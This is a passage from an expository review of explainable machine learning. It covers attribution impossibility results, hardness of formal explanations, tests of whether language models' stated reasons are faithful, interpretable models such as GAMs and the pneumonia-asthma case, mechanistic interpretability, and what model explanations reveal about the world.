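*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that using a feature's attribution to predict how changing the feature will affect a model's score can be no better than guessing. Many people use attributions this way. They expect a faster pulse to raise the score if the pulse has a positive attribution, and to have no effect if its attribution is zero.

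The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model adds up a separate effect for each input, it scores each input from that input's effect alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a family of models flexible enough to bend in a few places, as neural networks are. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to say whether raising an input would raise the output. For any rule the user follows, the worst-case success rate on models where the answer is yes and the worst-case success rate on models where it is no add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

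The proof relies on these methods' use of the model's behavior at the baseline, which may be far from the case in question. We can leave a model unchanged near the case and change it elsewhere until the attribution takes any value we like. A feature can therefore receive the same attribution whether the model's output rises or falls with it near the case. In the infection network, for example, the pulse has a Shapley value of 0 and an integrated gradient of −0.6, yet a faster pulse would raise the feverish patient's score.

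A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when used to infer the direction of an input's effect, or whether the network was sensitive to the input at all. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead changing the input, running the model again and looking at the result. This takes many runs if the question is broad, but only a few if, for example, a doctor wants to know how a slower pulse would change the prediction.

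This result limits what people can infer from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, but some more recent papers misstate it. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, although SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

### Explanations that are too hard to compute

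Some researchers look for explanations that are guaranteed to hold without exception. One kind is a sufficient reason, a set of inputs whose values determine the output whatever the other inputs are. In the hospital score with five named inputs, a fever, a fast pulse and recent surgery are a sufficient reason for "high risk", because three points are enough for that result. A short sufficient reason is also easy to read.

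*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) reports that finding the shortest guaranteed reason for a model's output is NP-complete for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size. So even when a person can follow every path through a tree, the shortest guaranteed reason for one of its outputs may be impractical to find.

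Requiring a reason to hold only with high probability doesn't always make it easier to compute. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that, for decision trees, finding such a reason for a single output remains NP-hard if the reason must contain nothing superfluous. Surprisingly, the equivalent reason for the model's overall behavior can be computed efficiently. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) finds that whether exact SHAP values are tractable depends on the type of model, the distribution of the data and the version of SHAP.

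These results concern exact answers in the hardest cases. A tree with 20 leaves poses no difficulty, and software can estimate SHAP values for a large network. But it generally cannot provide an explanation of a large network that is short, guaranteed and quick to find.

### Reasons that language models write

Large language models can write out reasons for their own answers, which Afroogh and colleagues call self-explanations. For example, a doctor who asks a model whether a patient has an infection might receive a paragraph that gives the patient's fever and fast pulse as reasons for the answer.

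A language model's explanation of its own answer differs from the other methods because no fixed formula connects it to the calculation behind the answer. LIME always fits its weights to the model's outputs, though the fit may be poor. A language model generates its reasons in the same way as any other text, so they may describe what influenced the answer or only what would usually justify one. Reasons written before the answer can affect it because they become part of the input from which the model generates the answer, but reasons written afterwards cannot.

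Researchers can test a model's written reasons without reading its weights. Suppose a doctor's question mentions that a senior colleague suspects an infection. A researcher could ask the question many times with and without that remark. If the remark changes the answer but the written reasons mention only temperature and pulse, they omit something that affected the answer. The researcher could also alter a step in the written reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on that step.

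Researchers can use both tests to expose unfaithful reasons but not to confirm that reasons are faithful, because they can only check for influences they have thought of. A fluent, medically sensible paragraph is not evidence of fidelity, just as the outline of a bird in a heat map is not. The paragraph may still be a good argument for the answer, and the doctor can check it against the patient.

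### Whether an approximation can be good enough

Rudin argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity could replace the black box, which implies that every other explanation is wrong somewhere and that the user usually cannot tell where. This argument applies to any explanation method. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted much of the premise when they introduced LIME, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model. Afroogh and colleagues repeat Rudin's argument and add that an explanation's faithfulness may be unknown.

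The argument is strongest against surrogate models, which are supposed to stand in for the original, as Dmitruka and Freivalds's decision tree was for the power-grid program. It is weaker against narrower claims, such as that a temperature below 38.3 °C would have avoided the alarm, or that the two contributions in the Shapley example were 18 and 12 points. Both claims are exactly correct. Such explanations are incomplete, though, and they mislead people who infer too much from them.

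Some explanations have perfect fidelity and are easier to read than the original model, such as the four-row table that reproduces the infection network's score for every patient. Afroogh and colleagues would say that a model with such an explanation is no longer a black box. This use of the term is reasonable, but it makes Rudin's conclusion true by definition, because any model with a completely successful explanation would no longer count as a black box.

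Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, but argues that they can still support scientific knowledge if their users acknowledge their limits and test them against evidence. To apply this argument outside science, someone must state what the approximation is for and how much error that purpose allows.

A limit on the error is hard to prove for a large network, so developers usually have to estimate the error from examples. LIME measures its fit on altered cases, but Slack and colleagues showed that a model can behave quite differently on those than on real ones. Developers would get better evidence by checking the explanation's predictions on real patients' data, with changes small enough to be plausible.

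How much error is tolerable depends on how the explanation will be used. A developer looking for the cause of a batch of false alarms can use a method whose explanations are wrong in one case in ten, because the developer will then test the suspected cause directly. The same error rate is a more serious problem for a patient who has been refused treatment because of a single score, since the explanation of that score may be one of the wrong ones.

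## Models whose own workings can be followed

If a doctor can read the model whose score led a hospital to refuse a patient treatment, nobody has to rely on an explanation that may be wrong. To make this possible, developers can either restrict a model's form before training so that the result is simple enough to read, or train an ordinary neural network and then try to work out what its parts do.

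### Scores, rules and curves

Doctors have long used hand-made risk scores like the one with five named inputs, and computers can now produce similar ones from data. One example from Rudin estimates how likely released prisoners are to be arrested again within three years. It adds points for repeated arrests, for arrests under local ordinances and for being aged 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2 points. A score of s means an estimated risk of 1/(1 + e^(1 − s)), which is 73% for this person and would be 88% with one more point.

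Rule lists and decision trees use a series of conditions instead. Older programs for building them choose one condition at a time and never reconsider, so they may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Newer ones search for the model that minimizes

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules or leaves).

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases. One such search, on records from Florida, produced three rules that predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This is better evidence against buying secret models than against using complex ones, because COMPAS seems to be secret rather than complex.

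A generalized additive model (GAM) is more flexible. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a baseline and each f is a curve for one input. When the model predicts a risk, g is the inverse of the logistic function, so the model adds up the curves' values and passes the total through the logistic function. Logistic regression does the same but allows only straight lines. In a GAM, the risk can stay flat until the age of 50 and then climb, and anyone can see this on a graph.

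No GAM could reproduce the small infection network, because in that network the effect of a faster pulse depends on the temperature. A GA2M adds terms that depend on two inputs at once, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people can read as heat maps. One such term could reproduce the network exactly. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used program, builds both kinds of model from many small decision trees.

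A single pixel means much less than an age or a blood pressure, so developers of image models often restrict the network's last step instead. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with typical examples it learned in training, and bases its output on the similarities. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes one that Barnett and colleagues built for mammograms. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and the training procedure penalized the network for relying on irrelevant regions. A doctor can see which region the network used and which typical lesions that region resembled. But an ordinary neural network still calculates the similarities, so the doctor can follow only the last step.

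### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains that they did so because another program had learned a rule from the data that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

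The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

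The researchers could have corrected the networks' error about asthma, for example by removing that input, but they worried more about what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have known. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, because they could change the weight on asthma from negative to positive or zero.

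Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M with 56 terms on another dataset from the same project, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model's graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, probably for the same reason. Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had not produced rules about them. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, says that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too.

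Caruana and colleagues say an expert can repair the model by deleting the term for asthma or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term makes the model treat patients with asthma like everyone else, which still understates their risk if they go without intensive care. An expert who redraws the graph has to choose how much asthma raises the risk, because too few patients with asthma went without intensive care to estimate it from the data.

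Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022) considers the original model good for health insurers, who presumably want to know how patients fare under the usual care, but not for decisions about treatment. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because asthma was associated with a lower risk of death among them too.

The GA2M was also accurate, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data, so they may have been slightly more accurate than the GA2M.

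### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin opposes black boxes in high-stakes decisions partly because post-hoc explanations do not match the model perfectly, and partly because people often have to combine a model's score with information the model lacks. COMPAS, for example, does not consider how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, though they would see the omission if they could read the model.

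Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of answers on a form with 130 questions, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. And when a black box explained by a second model goes wrong, developers have to troubleshoot both models.

Readable models can end up more accurate, because people can use them to find faults in the data. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from records that went back to the 19th century. Different algorithms performed within 1% of each other, but power engineers could read the logistic regression and comment on it. Correcting the data in response to their comments improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

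Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would put pressure on companies that profit from keeping their models secret. Interpretable models take more effort to develop, though, because finding the best small model is computationally hard and choosing the right restrictions on the model takes expertise.

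### Why many good models may include a simple one

The proposed ban would have little effect if equally accurate readable models were rare. Rudin argues that they are common, based on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect: for many datasets, many different models are about equally accurate.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with loan data from FICO, a US credit-scoring company. FICO released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, because the organizers thought no interpretable model would be accurate enough. Seven methods, including an eight-layer neural network, had accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, and the most accurate was an interpretable model. A decision tree with only seven leaves, which a computer found in 8.1 seconds, reached about 72%.

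The theory behind this starts with noise. Whether someone repays a loan may depend on whether they lose their job next year, which no model can predict, so even the best model makes many mistakes and a large number of others do almost as well. Every complex model also has a simpler one close to it, just as a shallow tree can approximate a deep one. If the set of good models is large enough, it includes some complex models and every model within a certain distance of them, and therefore some simple models too.

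The argument depends on how close the nearest simple model is to a good complex one. If it is far from all of them, even a large set of good models may not include it. The theory also doesn't identify the simple model, although *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests that developers could use it to judge whether a long search is worthwhile.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that the argument does not apply to tasks with little noise. A picture of a chair always has the same correct label, so models can keep improving until they make almost no mistakes. Rudin thinks this is why very complex networks dominate in vision and language but have made little difference to noisy problems.

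### Where readable models lose accuracy

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. The models' AUCs ranged only from 0.8395 to 0.8440. The best was a tabular foundation model, a large network already trained on many other tables. It took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while an EBM took a tenth of a second and its AUC was only 0.001 lower. Adding two inputs that tend to follow a diagnosis of heart disease raised every model's AUC by about 0.05, so the choice of inputs affected AUC far more than the choice of model.

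A readable model can be much less accurate if it leaves out interactions between inputs. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) compared models that predict how many bicycles people will rent. The typical error was 99.8 for an EBM with one curve per input and 49.4 for one that also modelled pairs of inputs. Pairs may help because, for example, eight in the morning may be busy on working days but quiet on Sundays. The better of two black-box models had an error of 40.6. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also reports that GAMs lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets.

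| Prediction | Measure | Readable model | Best black box compared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | Accuracy | 72% (seven-leaf tree) | 72.7% | Rudin and colleagues |
| Death from pneumonia | AUC | 0.857 (GA2M) | 0.849 | Caruana and colleagues |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | AUC | 0.7833 (GA2M) | 0.7835 | Caruana and colleagues |
| Past heart attack | AUC | 0.8430 (EBM) | 0.8440 | Bin Tareaf and colleagues |
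| California house prices | Error (lower is better) | 0.462 (EBM with pairs) | 0.469 | Koike |
| Bicycle rentals | Error (lower is better) | 49.4 (EBM with pairs) | 40.6 | Koike |

Black-box models for tabular data are also improving. *TabTune* (2025) reports that tabular foundation models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, an advantage that did not appear in the heart attack data. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), Miftachov, Charron and Valentin changed the last step of such models so that every prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes in the training data. A user can see which training cases influenced a prediction and by how much, but the network that sets the weights is still opaque. On 55 datasets, the altered models performed about as well as existing ones.

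The choice among readable models also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually performed best at predicting quantities. Methods explicitly designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train.

Some partly readable networks have performed well on images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that networks that reason from learned cases have matched the accuracy of unrestricted ones. Grote describes BagNets, which add up the evidence from small patches of an image and came close to the best networks on a standard test. Neither design is readable all the way from the pixels to the answer. In language, the leading models are all large networks, and no score or short tree comes close to their performance.

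### When a readable model is not enough

Grote defends readable models in medicine, but with reservations. A regression or a decision tree is unlikely to replace a deep network that does very well on a clinical task, so Grote places more hope in hybrids such as the mammogram network. That network's AUC was about seven points lower than the radiologists', and how it compares with an unrestricted network is unclear. Grote also questions whether a heat map built into a network's last layers is more faithful than one added afterwards.

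Simplicity can also mislead people about how much they understand. Grote points out that a tree with enough branches becomes unreadable, and cites research in which people struggled to notice glitches even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in. Caruana and colleagues built a model for hospital readmissions that has more than 4,000 terms. They argue that a doctor needs to see only the terms that matter most for a particular patient, usually fewer than a hundred. This helps with one patient, but something like the asthma pattern could go unnoticed among the other terms.

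Grote prefers a model that works predictably in different hospitals to one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. Some of the apparent advantage of complex models may also come from fitting the quirks of a standard test. But Grote admits that the case against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is empirical, and that a new kind of network could overturn it.

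Koike argues that many of the curves in GA2Ms are too jagged for people to understand. The proposed remedy, BAM, limits each term to a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. With 15 such terms, its error for bicycle rentals was 66.0, which is lower than a GAM's but clearly higher than the 49.4 of an ordinary EBM with pairs. So there can be a trade-off between accuracy and readability among readable models, even when the best of them rivals a black box.

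Having many good models to choose from is an opportunity, but it is also a problem for people trying to interpret them. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that equally accurate GAMs can have very different curves. In the loan data, scrambling an outside estimate of the applicant's risk increased the boosted trees' error by 18% but the logistic regression's by only 2%. Someone who looked at only one of these models could easily mistake patterns specific to that model for facts about borrowers.

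Readers may learn nothing from a model whose inputs are uninformative. The v1–v5 score is as short as the named one, but a doctor could not spot an asthma problem in it. Even a familiar name can mislead, as in the pneumonia data, where 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. Rudin assumes meaningful inputs in the claim about accuracy and regards constructing them as part of the work. Caruana and colleagues could also reply that they discovered how the heart rates were coded only because the graph looked strange.

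The ability to edit a model may matter less than the pneumonia case suggests. At a single threshold, the EBM in the heart attack study detected a smaller share of women's heart attacks than men's, with an average gap of 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap to 4.3 points, and instead softening those terms and giving each sex its own baseline reduced it to 1.0. But setting separate thresholds for men and women reduced a black box's gap to 1.1. The EBM's advantage was that Bin Tareaf and colleagues could see which inputs interacted with sex, such as age and smoking.

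### Reading a trained network

The second route is to find out how an unrestricted network works. In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is something that part of a network responds to, such as a curve in an image. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out a task. Researchers test their ideas about features and circuits with interventions. They change a value inside the network, as in the earlier example of setting node A to zero, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

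The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook discuss a larger case in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. For each neuron in the early layers, they first had a computer generate an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They then used these images to sort the neurons into families, one of which seemed to respond to curves.

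The team then followed the connections back towards the input. The earliest neurons in the circuit respond to edges at particular angles. Later ones combine these into rough lines, then into lines and slight curves, and finally into full curves. The same arrangement recurs for curves at different angles, so the team did not have to study each one separately. The circuit involves about 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe what they do.

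To rule out that the neurons were responding to particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves. The neurons responded regardless of color and whether or not the shape was filled in. One member of the team then built a curve detector by setting its weights by hand to match the description, and it responded to images much as the original did.

Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, since a wrong description would probably have produced a detector that behaved differently. The test shows that the proposed method can detect curves in this way, but it is weaker evidence that the network uses that method rather than another, because different mechanisms can sometimes produce the same responses. Olah and colleagues had also traced the connections in the original, which makes a coincidence less likely. But their account covers only the first five layers, so it does not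 explain why the network labels a photograph "dog".

In language models, a single feature is often spread over many neurons, so researchers use a second network to separate the features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied such a method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". However, the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it did not show how the model selects which earlier words to use.

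### A different kind of understanding

Kästner and Crook argue that post-hoc methods such as LIME and counterfactuals answer narrow questions, and that collecting the answers cannot show how a whole system functions. They compare these methods to EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity but cannot reveal the brain's structure. Even a method that describes a model's overall behavior, such as a graph of the average effect of one input, does not show how the model's parts produce it.

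One example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A heat map could show that the label mattered but not why the network relied on it. Researchers who studied CLIP's inner layers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict that other labels will cause similar mistakes without testing each one.

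Mechanistic interpretability is also post-hoc because it begins after training, and Olah's team used some of the same tools as other explainers. Kästner and Crook say that the difference lies in how researchers combine the tools, forming a hypothesis about the mechanism and testing it in several ways, as biologists do. If so, a single heat map and a full account of a circuit may differ more in degree than in kind. Still, the CLIP example gives a reason to expect the same mistake in new cases, which a heat map of one image could not.

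Large networks may be too big to follow, since nobody could inspect the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 one by one, and researchers may lack the concepts to describe what such networks have learned. Kästner and Crook reply that patterns recur within a network, that software can do some of the searching, and that scientists often invent new concepts. Neuroscientists still do not understand the brain after decades of work, but networks are much easier to experiment on.

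They accept that the work is slow and expensive and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They also think that researchers who understand a network well enough may be able to rebuild it as a transparent model. The hand-built curve detector is a small example, because its designer knew what every weight was for.

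## What an explanation of a model can show about the world

Someone who knows what every part of a model does may still know very little about the outcome it predicts. Caruana and colleagues could see that asthma lowered their pneumonia model's risk scores, but asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia.

Oh distinguishes model understanding, which is grasping why the model gave a patient a low risk score, from phenomenon understanding, which is grasping why patients survive pneumonia. The two are easy to confuse because the same sentence can answer both questions. For example, "the risk is low because the patient has asthma" correctly explains the score, but asthma does not make pneumonia less dangerous.

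### Three functions and the gaps between them

Oh separates the two questions with three functions. The true relation between the inputs and the outcome is f, the relation that the model has learned is h, and the explanation, such as the weighted sum that LIME fits, is p. (Oh writes the last two as h* and p*.) A model that people can read is its own explanation, so the only gap is between h and f. With a black box there are two gaps, and the errors can add up:

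distance(f, p) ≤ distance(f, h) + distance(h, p).

An imperfect explanation of an accurate model can describe the world more accurately than a readable model does. If a model is off by 2 points on average, and an explanation differs from the model by 3, the explanation could be off by as much as 5, which is still better than a readable model that is off by 8.

| Gap | Question | Evidence that narrows it | What remains open |
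|---|---|---|---|
| f and h | Does the model predict well? | Tests on new cases, background knowledge | How the model does it |
| h and p | Does the explanation match the model? | Changing inputs or weights and running the model again | Whether the model is right |
| f and p | Is the explanation right about the world? | Measurements and experiments on the phenomenon | Whether the model works that way |

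A researcher can have strong evidence about one gap and none about another. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights to test heat maps, they learned about the gap between h and p but nothing about birds. A high AUC on new patients is evidence only about the gap between f and h.

### Whether opacity stands in the way

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that when scientists cannot learn about the world from a model, the reason is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model with the world, rather than their inability to follow the model. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

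The idea comes from a model that is easy to follow. Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin to the nearest free square whenever more than 70% of its neighbors were of the other kind. By the time no coin needed to move, the board was segregated. This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that mild individual preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism, but not that they had done so in any real city. Years later, researchers found limited evidence that such preferences affect where people move. That evidence reduced the link uncertainty, whereas knowing how a computer carried out each move would not have.

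Sullivan then compares three equally opaque neural networks. One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link between the model and the disease is strong.

Another network, deep patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It predicted diabetes without complications poorly, although its developers had expected this to be easy. They suspected that routine check-ups were the reason, because these include diabetes screening and so the number of tests did not distinguish the patients who would develop the disease. The network may therefore be responding partly to doctors' decisions to order tests, and it is uncertain how far its predictions reflect the causes of disease.

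The last network used photographs from dating sites to predict whether people identified as gay or straight. Given five photographs of each person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But as they acknowledged, many of the features it used reflected grooming or how people pose for such pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that, despite its accuracy, the network gives no understanding of why sexual orientations differ.

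These cases show that the link matters, but they cannot show that opacity is unimportant, because all three networks are equally opaque. The last case suggests that opacity does matter, since the objection about grooming depends on knowing something about what the network responds to. Sullivan accepts that scientists need a general idea of how a model works, and suggests that heat maps and similar tests can provide it. That may be optimistic, because heat maps often fail tests of fidelity.

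Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that scientists need stronger evidence for the link and more transparency about the model when a mistaken conclusion could do more harm.

### Questions for the whole model

Even with a strong link, it is not obvious how to learn about the world from a model's millions of weights. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure. It begins with traditional scientific models, in which every part stands for something. For example, an imaginary researcher, Laura, uses real data from Portuguese schools to study how language skills relate to math skills. She fits a straight line, which predicts a math grade of 10.46 out of 20 for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, and adds 0.77 for each further point in Portuguese. Both numbers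 describe something about students.

Laura then trains a neural network on all the available information about each student. Its typical error is about 3 grade points, compared with 4 for the line, but its weights do not describe anything in particular. Even a part of a network that seems meaningful may not be. In one image network, the same unit responded to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Freiesleben and colleagues call the analysis of single parts a "hopeless enterprise". Work on curve detectors and on separating mixed features now makes that seem too strong, but even a perfectly clear feature would describe the network, not the students.

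Their alternative is to treat the model as representing the world only as a whole. If a model minimizes the average squared error, the best possible version of it, m, gives the expected outcome for any combination of inputs. Laura wants to know the expected math grade, Y, of students with a certain Portuguese grade, P. Probability theory connects the two:

E[Y | P] = E[m(X) | P],

where X is everything the model knows about a student, including P. In words, Laura takes students with a Portuguese grade of 12, with their other characteristics as they really occur, and averages the model's predictions for them. Her network is only an approximation of m, but if it is close to m, her answer will be close to the right one.

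The full procedure has five steps. Laura states her question as a formula, checks that the best possible model could answer it, defines the calculation, carries it out on the available data, and estimates the uncertainty. The uncertainty comes from model error, because the network is not the best possible model, and from estimation error, because she has a limited number of students to average over. In the example, most of the uncertainty was model error. The answer was fairly precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and much less precise outside that range, where there were few students. The margins of error assume that the training procedure would find the best model on average, and nobody can test that assumption.

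This account helps us decide whether to fill in a missing blood pressure from all patients or only from those of the same age, a choice that Shapley values left open. Freiesleben and colleagues would say that the answer depends on whether we are auditing the model or learning about the world. An auditor may want to know how the model treats unrealistic combinations of inputs, but a scientist who wants to learn about real patients from their age should use only realistic combinations.

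Laura's example illustrates how the procedure works, but she doesn't need it, since she has the students' math grades and could average those. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that scientists should use a more direct method when one is available. They recommend theirs when the inputs are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future, so that the model can predict the missing outcomes.

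### Hypotheses from imperfect explanations

Oh draws on both Sullivan and Freiesleben and colleagues to defend post-hoc explanations in science. The defense rests on two conditions.

The first condition, which Oh calls mediated understanding, is that scientists move back and forth between the model's behavior, the explanation, their knowledge of the field and tests on the world. They use an explanation to form a hypothesis, test it with an experiment, and use the result to help choose what to explain next. The other condition, bounded factivity, is that scientists say where an explanation departs from the truth, much as physicists say when they are ignoring friction.

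Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue, in which explanations of a network led researchers to measure how close fat cells lay to the clusters of cells that make insulin. The measurement compared p with f directly. A result that supports the hypothesis does so even if the explanation misdescribed the network, but it does not show that the network relied on fat cells.

This is a good answer to Rudin's objection about fidelity, but only for hypotheses that researchers then test. In that case, an unfaithful explanation wastes their time and experiments but need not leave them with a false belief. The answer does not help a doctor who has to act on the explanation without waiting for a test.

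Another objection is that people tend to see what they expect in an explanation. Oh replies that human experts have the same weakness and nobody concludes that we should ignore them, but that doesn't make the bias any less of a problem. Oh's stronger point is that researchers can examine the inside of a model far more systematically than the inside of an expert's head. Oh admits that the defense rests mainly on one case study and that bounded factivity does not yet have measurable criteria, so it is unclear how large a departure from the truth is acceptable.

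### Accurate descriptions and bad advice

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* that explainable AI methods generally provide descriptions rather than explanations. They borrow the distinction from the statistician Galit Shmueli. A description summarizes patterns in data, a prediction estimates the outcome for a new patient, and an explanation identifies causes, so a doctor can use it to work out what would happen if a patient stopped smoking.

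To demonstrate this, they simulated patients, so they knew the causes in advance. In the simulation, smoking raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure causes kidney disease. Age also causes kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease put people in the hospital. Diabetes causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin, but insulin has no effect on the kidneys.

Carriero and colleagues trained boosted trees on 20,000 simulated hospital patients. The model's inputs included each patient's age and whether they smoked, had high blood pressure or took insulin, but not whether they had diabetes. On 100,000 new patients, the model had an AUC of 0.80, and its risk estimates matched how often the predicted disease occurred. The researchers then calculated SHAP values.

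| Input | True effect on kidney disease | Pattern in the SHAP values | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Raises the risk through blood pressure | Least important input | The model already knows who has high blood pressure |
| Age | Raises the risk | Older patients get lower scores | The data include only hospital patients |
| Insulin | None | Strongest association with the disease | Insulin indicates diabetes, which the model cannot see |

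The result for age is the most surprising, but a small invented example can reproduce it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 younger people and 40 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease, so the older group has twice the risk. Everyone with kidney disease goes to the hospital, as do 20 younger and 360 older people with other illnesses. In the hospital, 20 of the 40 younger patients have kidney disease (50%), but only 40 of the 400 older ones do (10%). A model trained on this hospital's patients should give older patients lower scores.

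The problem in this example would remain even if SHAP and the model had no faults and the gaps between f and h and between h and p were both zero. The relation f predicts who has kidney disease in this hospital, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen if something changed. Taking patients off insulin would not protect their kidneys and would probably make them sicker. A readable model would not help, because its coefficients would describe the same associations.

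A good model can also show an odd pattern. If doctors rejected this one because it gives older patients lower scores, they would lose a tool that works well in the hospital.

Carriero and colleagues accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, so they do not contradict Oh. But their example shows a risk in Oh's approach. Researchers who tested the inputs in order of importance would start with insulin and leave smoking until last. Experiments would correct the mistake about insulin, but the researchers might never test smoking.

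Freiesleben and colleagues agree that an ordinary model represents associations only, but they mention some exceptions, including one that involves the partial dependence plot. To make this plot, we give every patient the same value of one input, leave their other inputs unchanged, average the predictions, and repeat for other values. The plot shows a causal effect if the model is accurate enough and its other inputs meet the backdoor criterion. Roughly, they have to account for anything that influences both the chosen input and the outcome, without including anything that the chosen input affects. The kidney model fails this criterion for insulin because it leaves out diabetes, and for smoking because it includes blood pressure. We can tell only because we already know the causes, and for most real diseases nobody has a complete diagram of them.

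The kidney model is also a useful test of Sullivan's position, because it is accurate but explains very little. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that machine learning models already have a firm empirical basis, but that scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the patterns the models find. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty and classes the models as phenomenological, meaning that they fit the observations without giving a mechanism. The formulas for the density of dark matter halos also seem to be phenomenological.

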